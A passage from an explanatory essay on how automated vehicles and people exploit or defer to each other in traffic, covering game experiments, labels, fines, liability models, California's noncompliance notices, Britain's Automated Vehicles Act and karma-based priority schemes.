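Much of the improvement over the neutral instructions probably came from avoiding collisions, since a network told simply to put safety before going first did almost as well. The three principles raised the joint score by only another 12%, and they seem to matter most for keeping a network safe without making it too timid. Networks that imitated the recorded players did worse in simulated games. The one trained only on the smoothest encounters did worst of these, apparently because it had never learned to recover from a bad start.

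These norms help people and machines decide who goes first, but they don't ensure that each gets a turn. A car that always goes ahead of people who always wait satisfies the second principle. The test could not detect this kind of exploitation over time. It also could not show whether people would exploit a partner they knew was a machine, because they thought they might be playing another person.

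The third principle the researchers gave the models was that a car loses less in a collision than a pedestrian, so the car should be somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian more careful. This reflects how people played, since the car tended to go first even when neither side had a head start. But supporters of pedestrian priority object to this arrangement, in which people on foot give way because they are the ones who would get hurt.

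Local customs can also conflict with the law. In the virtual-reality study by Yang, Chang and colleagues, only four of the 50 drivers mentioned the rule that the driver on the left should yield when two cars arrive together. Many believed priority depended on who was turning. A car that learned from these drivers would fit in at the junctions they use but also learn their mistakes.

### When the remedies conflict

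A car with a high courtesy weight avoids delaying anyone, including a driver who has just cut in. For the car to impose even a small delay as a deterrent, its designers have to lower the weight for that driver. The weight is then conditional, like the cooperation of the fair agents. But the car may misjudge people. A driver who cuts in may be rushing to hospital or may not have seen the car, and a pedestrian who steps out at a crossing may be entitled to.

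Timing can reduce the conflict between deterrence and safety. While there is enough room, a car with priority can keep its speed and make clear that it intends to go. Once a collision becomes possible, the car has to give way whatever the other person has done. If it imposes a delay, it should do so after the danger has passed, for example by moving off slowly. People would still know that the car will always stop, but they would gain less from making it stop.

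This works better against drivers than pedestrians. A driver who has forced their way into a queue may still be stuck near the car they pushed past, whereas a pedestrian who has made a car stop is soon on the other pavement, where the car can no longer delay them. To deter pedestrians, the car would have to use its horn or stop closer to them, which are also the methods most likely to frighten someone who has done nothing wrong. Fines could deter pedestrians without frightening them, but the car cannot impose those itself.

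No experiment has yet tested a car that combines courtesy with this kind of restrained deterrence. Researchers could adapt Cooper and colleagues' bridge game to do this. Participants would meet a different car from the same fleet in every round, and the cars would impose delays of two, four or eight seconds during the encounter. If a four-second delay is enough to cancel the gain from pushing in, people who care only about their earnings should stop pushing in at some delay between four and eight seconds. Giving some participants an occasional good reason to hurry would show how often the cars punished the wrong people.

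## Which labels, fines and liability rules change the incentives?

A car can make pushing in less rewarding, but lawmakers can also fine people who do it, decide who pays after a crash, and penalise companies whose vehicles push in. But most existing rules are meant to prevent crashes, so they do little about driving that is lawful but inconsiderate.

### Telling people that a vehicle drives itself

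A label gives people information and leaves them to decide how to use it. The main argument for labels is safety. Şahin and colleagues point out that drivers often use hand gestures to let someone pass, which a driverless car cannot do. A pedestrian who sees the label knows that nobody will wave them across and can watch how the car moves instead. A label can also show police that a person reading behind the wheel may be doing so legally.

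Labels could make cautious vehicles easier to exploit. In the game of chicken, a machine that always yields does worse when people can recognise it, while one that never yields does better. A law requiring labels could therefore disadvantage the vehicles that yield most and favour those that yield least, provided that people knew how each company's vehicles drove.

Two experiments show how disclosure can affect cooperation. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues described a learning program that could send its partner short prewritten messages. In repeated games, people cooperated with it about as often as they did with each other.

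In a 2019 study, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and their colleagues tested whether such cooperation survives when people are told their partner is a bot. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about which it was and misled the others. When people thought the bot was human, it drew more cooperation than human partners did. It lost that advantage when people knew it was a bot, and their bias persisted even as they experienced its cooperative play.

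Hiding a machine's identity can therefore increase cooperation, but only by misleading people. The result may also depend on how people interact with the machine. The British students who chatted with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI and still cooperated in more than 80% of rounds. On the road, Jenness and colleagues found no significant increase in close cut-ins when a car carried a self-driving sign, although the drivers around it had little experience with such cars.

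Rules on external lights are still developing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has recommended a blue-green lamp to show when an automated driving system is engaged. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise lights for this. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which summarises the state's latest rules, lists no requirement for such a light.

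A lamp that marks a car as automated would make the most difference on private cars that look ordinary and drive themselves only some of the time, since people can already recognise most robotaxis by their conspicuous sensors. If the light instead shows what the car is about to do, people may not wait for it. In Şahin and colleagues' virtual street, automated cars shone a blue light as they slowed down, but one participant reported crossing without waiting for it, having learned that these cars always stop.

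### Fining people who push in

Fines can restrain drivers and pedestrians who exploit an automated vehicle. Against a machine that is certain to yield, pushing ahead gains a person 30 points. If a fine of *F* points follows with probability *q*, it costs an average of *qF*, so pushing ahead stops paying when:

*qF* > 30

If one offence in 20 leads to a fine, *q* is 5% and the fine must exceed 600 points, six times the most a player can earn in one round. If the authorities also mistakenly fine 1% of the people who yielded, the condition becomes (0.05 − 0.01)*F* > 30, and the fine must exceed 750 points.

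The fine needed to deter a pedestrian from making a car stop can be small. If the pedestrian saves 20 seconds and values time at $20 an hour, the saving is worth about 11 cents. At a 5% chance of punishment, a fine of just over $2.22 would outweigh it. If only one offence in 10,000 led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $1,111. Few legislators would impose that for delaying a taxi by a few seconds, so fines work only if enforcement is reasonably likely.

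In the virtual street experiment, a police officer who caught people only half the time still deterred many of them from stepping out, which is some evidence that people respond to uncertain punishment. But a 50% chance of punishment is very high for traffic, and participants could see the officer before they decided. The experiment doesn't show whether a 1% chance of getting a letter weeks later would have the same effect.

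Fines can also weaken the norm they are meant to protect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. They reported that more parents came late after the fine began, and that lateness did not fall when the centres dropped it. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a charge for a service. Drivers might likewise feel entitled to cut in if the fine for it were small and predictable.

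### Vehicle cameras as evidence

Automated vehicles carry cameras, so they could make punishment much more likely. If their recordings raised *q* from 5% to 50%, the fine in the chicken game would need to exceed only 60 points instead of 600. Recordings could also reduce mistaken fines by showing whether the person had a good reason to go, such as avoiding another vehicle.

The objection is that a fleet using its cameras to look for offenders would become a moving surveillance system run by a private company, and most of the people it recorded would have done nothing wrong. The intrusion would be greater for pedestrians than for drivers, because police can trace a car by its number plate but might need face recognition to identify a stranger on foot.

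Fairness is also a problem because the company holds the recordings. It could report people who cut in front of its vehicles but not disclose when its vehicles cut in front of people. A law could reduce both problems by letting companies keep only the seconds around a sudden stop and requiring them to release the recording to either side in a dispute. The law could also limit fines to acts that endanger someone, though minor exploitation would then go unpunished.

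### Fining the operator

Fines can also give a company a reason to change how its vehicles drive, but only if they cost the company more than it earns from the behaviour. Parking tickets in San Francisco show how fines can fail to do this. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July.

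*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, about $115 a ticket or roughly $12,000 a week. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it pays through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve how its vehicles park. The figures show that a company can pay thousands of small fines and keep operating, but not whether each vehicle parks worse than before, because the number of tickets rose as the service grew.

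Most of these tickets have little to do with courtesy. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. A newer Californian rule is closer to the problem of exploitation because it depends on how long a vehicle holds people up, which is the kind of burden that counts in the four-part test. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the rule penalises companies when their vehicles obstruct emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. But a merge that delays another driver by six seconds is far below any such limit.

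### Who pays after a crash

Liability rules determine who pays for the losses from a crash, which affects how much care each side takes. The main concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. If a robotaxi company paid for every crash involving its vehicles, a driver who cut in front of one could still be injured but wouldn't have to pay for repairs.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model liability as a game with three kinds of player. A lawmaker chooses how to divide blame. A manufacturer then chooses how much to spend on sensors, which determines how much care its vehicles take. Finally, drivers choose how much care to take around those vehicles. Care is a burden on each side, but it makes crashes less likely and less severe.

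The model uses comparative negligence, under which each side pays according to how far it fell short of the care expected of it. Let *H* be the driver's care, *A* the automated vehicle's care, and *k* the standard set for drivers divided by the standard set for automated vehicles. The driver's share of the loss is:

(*k*/*H*) / (*k*/*H* + 1/*A*)

If both sides take equal care, this simplifies to *k*/(*k* + 1). The table shows how three values of *k* divide the blame and affect care in the model.

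| *k* | Driver's share of the loss at equal care | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (stricter on automated vehicles) | 17% | Automated vehicles take great care and drivers take little |
| 1 (same standard) | 50% | Drivers take less care around automated vehicles than around each other |
| 5 (stricter on drivers) | 83% | Drivers take more care, but less as automated vehicles become common |

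Drivers relax even under equal standards because their care prevents fewer crashes when the other vehicle is already careful. In the model's basic version, the chance of a crash in an encounter is 1/(10*A* + 10*H* + 1), where *A* is the automated vehicle's care and *H* is the human driver's. If both are 0.5, a driver who raises their care to 0.6 cuts the chance from 9.1% to 8.3%. If the automated vehicle's care is 1.5, the same effort cuts the chance only from 4.8% to 4.5%, which prevents less than a third as many crashes.

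Di and colleagues call any such reduction in care moral hazard, but it is not always exploitation. A driver who relaxes because the road is safer may leave no one worse off. In the basic version of their model, the total crash rate still falls as automated vehicles become more common, even though drivers take less care.

The best rule for society does not aim to eliminate moral hazard either. The lawmaker in the model minimises the combined cost of crashes and precautions, and the researchers assume that automated vehicles can provide a given level of care more cheaply than people can. The best rule is stricter on drivers while automated vehicles are a minority, then stricter on the vehicles once they make up more than half of traffic, which leads drivers to take less care. Di and colleagues warn that being too strict on automated vehicles early on could halt their development.

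In the model, the manufacturer can also exploit human drivers. When the researchers made the manufacturer put much more weight on saving money on sensors, its vehicles took less care than human drivers, who had to drive more carefully to compensate. Adding more automated vehicles made the roads less safe until they reached about 40% of traffic. The researchers call this case possibly unrealistic but use it to argue for regulating or subsidising the technology.

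These results come from numerical examples rather than crash data. The model includes only one manufacturer and assumes that drivers always know which vehicles are automated. An attempt to match it to real crashes miscalculates 69 crashes divided by 8,295 incidents as 0.08, when the answer is about 0.008. The directions of the effects are therefore more useful than the exact thresholds.

A larger limitation is that liability usually matters only after a crash. If the other vehicle brakes in time, neither a driver who cuts in front of an automated vehicle nor the company operating an aggressive robotaxi owes anything for the delay. Better braking therefore makes crash liability less useful against exploitation, because fewer of these encounters end in a claim.

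Liability rules can be written so that people still have a reason to be careful. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, but pays less if the injured person was partly at fault.

### California's notices for driverless vehicles

When a car has no driver, police have no one to ticket, so California's Assembly Bill 1777 created a notice that an officer can issue to the company. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, presented it as a way to collect evidence as well as to enforce traffic law. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) said that, with enough data, the DMV could track vehicle safety better and adjust companies' permits.

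The system took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An officer sees an alleged traffic violation and issues a notice to the company, either by leaving it in the vehicle or by sending it.
2. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving could have injured someone.
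3. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it fails to report the notice in time.

Some news reports call these notices tickets, but the DMV's memo does not mention a fine. According to a DMV statement that The Washington Times (2026) repeats from another news outlet, the department investigates each notice and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, it may lose its permit or face restrictions. Under the new regulations, the DMV can also limit how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

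Losing access to a market costs a company far more than a $115 ticket. The threat is credible, since *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. But a regulator is unlikely to suspend a fleet because its cars take a few too many gaps in traffic. Small, frequent penalties might work better, as they might for pedestrians, but companies face none for discourtesy.

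The notices cover some driving that could exploit people, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian. An officer must have seen an alleged violation to issue one, so they do not cover driving that is discourteous but legal. A robotaxi that took every gap other drivers offered and never left one for anyone could drive for years without receiving a notice.

The new data rules may help regulators detect people exploiting robotaxis. Companies must now report hard braking and the miles their vehicles travel, so regulators could calculate each fleet's rate of hard braking per mile. If that rate rose on similar streets with the same software, it could mean that people were cutting in or stepping out more often. The reports would need to give the cause of each stop to rule out other explanations. They would also not capture cases where a robotaxi forces a person to brake, because the hard braking happens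 in the other vehicle.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles can drive themselves on public roads. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

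In June 2025, the government said it would allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

The Act may go further than California's notices. Britain already makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for other people if this inconveniences them. The Act's test for automated vehicles is partly whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same thing. A vehicle that regularly pulled out and made others brake could therefore break the rules even if it endangered nobody.

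How far this standard protects courtesy will depend on what the safety principles say and how regulators apply them. A driver can be careful and competent without ever letting anyone in from a side road, and the law on inconsiderate driving does not clearly require drivers to do so. The standard could stop a vehicle from forcing its way into a queue, but probably not from accepting favours without returning them. It also applies only to the vehicle, so it does not stop people from exploiting the vehicle's caution.

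### Paying with money or with turns

Another approach is to charge people for going first and compensate those who yield. If the charge were in money, a driver in a hurry could pay to go first, but a wealthy driver could do so every day. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, by Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), argues that people often reject such schemes as unfair. New York City did not introduce a congestion charge until 2025, almost 73 years after the economist William Vickrey conceived the idea, and the peak charge was $9 rather than the $15 first proposed.

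Asking drivers how urgent their journeys are does not work, because everyone has a reason to claim the greatest urgency. A karma scheme solves this by giving each road user a limited budget of points that nobody can buy or sell. When two users meet, both bid, and the higher bidder goes first and gives up points. The scheme shares these points among all users, so people who yield gain points they can use later.

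*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three cars. In the example below, each driver is in a hurry once, and each car in an encounter receives three points from the shared payments.

| Encounter | Goes first | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple has 9, bids 6 and ends with 6 | Blue has 9, bids 2 and ends with 12 |
| 2 | Blue has 12, bids 6 and ends with 9 | Orange has 9, bids 3 and ends with 12 |
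| 3 | Orange has 12, bids 6 and ends with 9 | Purple has 6, bids 1 and ends with 9 |

Each driver goes first when in a hurry, waits once, and finishes with nine points. A driver who bid six every time would go from nine points to six and then to three, too few to bid six again. A car that always yielded would build up points to use later, whereas without the points system it gets nothing for yielding.

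Theory and one experiment with people support the idea. In Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, self-interested agents in a model of this kind did almost as well overall as agents under central control. In the experiment, 400 people recruited online took part in groups of 20. They met in random pairs over 50 rounds, and in each round they learned privately how much winning was worth to them. About 90% did better than they would have if the winners had been picked at random, and most of the others had stopped taking part.

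The possible gain depends on how people's needs vary. For some participants, winning a round was worth five points half the time and one point otherwise. Giving every turn to whoever valued it more would have raised their average score by a third compared with assigning turns at random. For others, winning was worth nine points a quarter of the time and one point otherwise, and the possible gain was a half. Participants earned less than the theoretical best, mainly because they bid too much when they had little need to win.

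No participant was driving, and the computer enforced every result. On a road, a driver who lost the bidding could go anyway. The scheme therefore seems most practical among automated vehicles whose software obeys it, but limiting it to them would leave out encounters between people and machines, where exploitation is the concern. Also, if each car in a fleet had an account and the company could pool the points, it could send out empty cars to earn points by yielding, then spend those points to speed up paying customers.

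Pedestrians are the hardest to include. They would need a phone or another device to bid, which would exclude some children, older people and visitors, and could reveal where everyone walked. A car must also stop for someone in the road, however few points they have. Giving every pedestrian automatic priority would avoid these problems, but then karma could not discourage anyone from stepping out to make cars brake. A city could instead run one account for all the pedestrians at a signalled crossing and bid more as more people waited. This would divide crossing time without tracking anyone, though it would not help between crossings.

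### Which direction each instrument addresses

| Instrument | People who exploit automated vehicles | Automated vehicles that exploit people | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No restraint, and may help them choose targets | Little restraint, though complaints become easier | Cautious vehicles suffer most |
| Fines on road users | Restrained if punishment is likely enough | Not restrained | Surveillance, mistaken fines, and fines that people treat as a fee |
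| Fines on operators | Not restrained | Restrained if fines exceed the gain | Companies treat fines as a running cost |
| Crash liability | Restrained mainly where a crash is likely | Restrained mainly where a crash is likely | Strictness towards one side can make the other less careful |
| Notices and permits | Not restrained | Restrained where driving breaks a rule | Companies may make software too timid |
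| Karma | Restrained if they take part and obey | Restrained if the software obeys | People without an account lose out |

Rules aimed at one side can increase exploitation by the other. A company facing notices and the loss of its permit has a reason to make its vehicles yield whenever in doubt. The game theory predicts that people will then push ahead of them more often. If a city fines those people, they may do so less, and companies could then program their vehicles to go first more often.

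Regulators could watch for both problems by requiring companies to report their vehicles' yield balance, the difference between how often they give way and how often others give way to them. This measure would include lawful driving that produces no crash, ticket or notice, and a regulator could publish it for each company before deciding whether a penalty was needed. Outside observers would have to check some of the encounters, because companies would have an incentive to overstate how often their vehicles give way.
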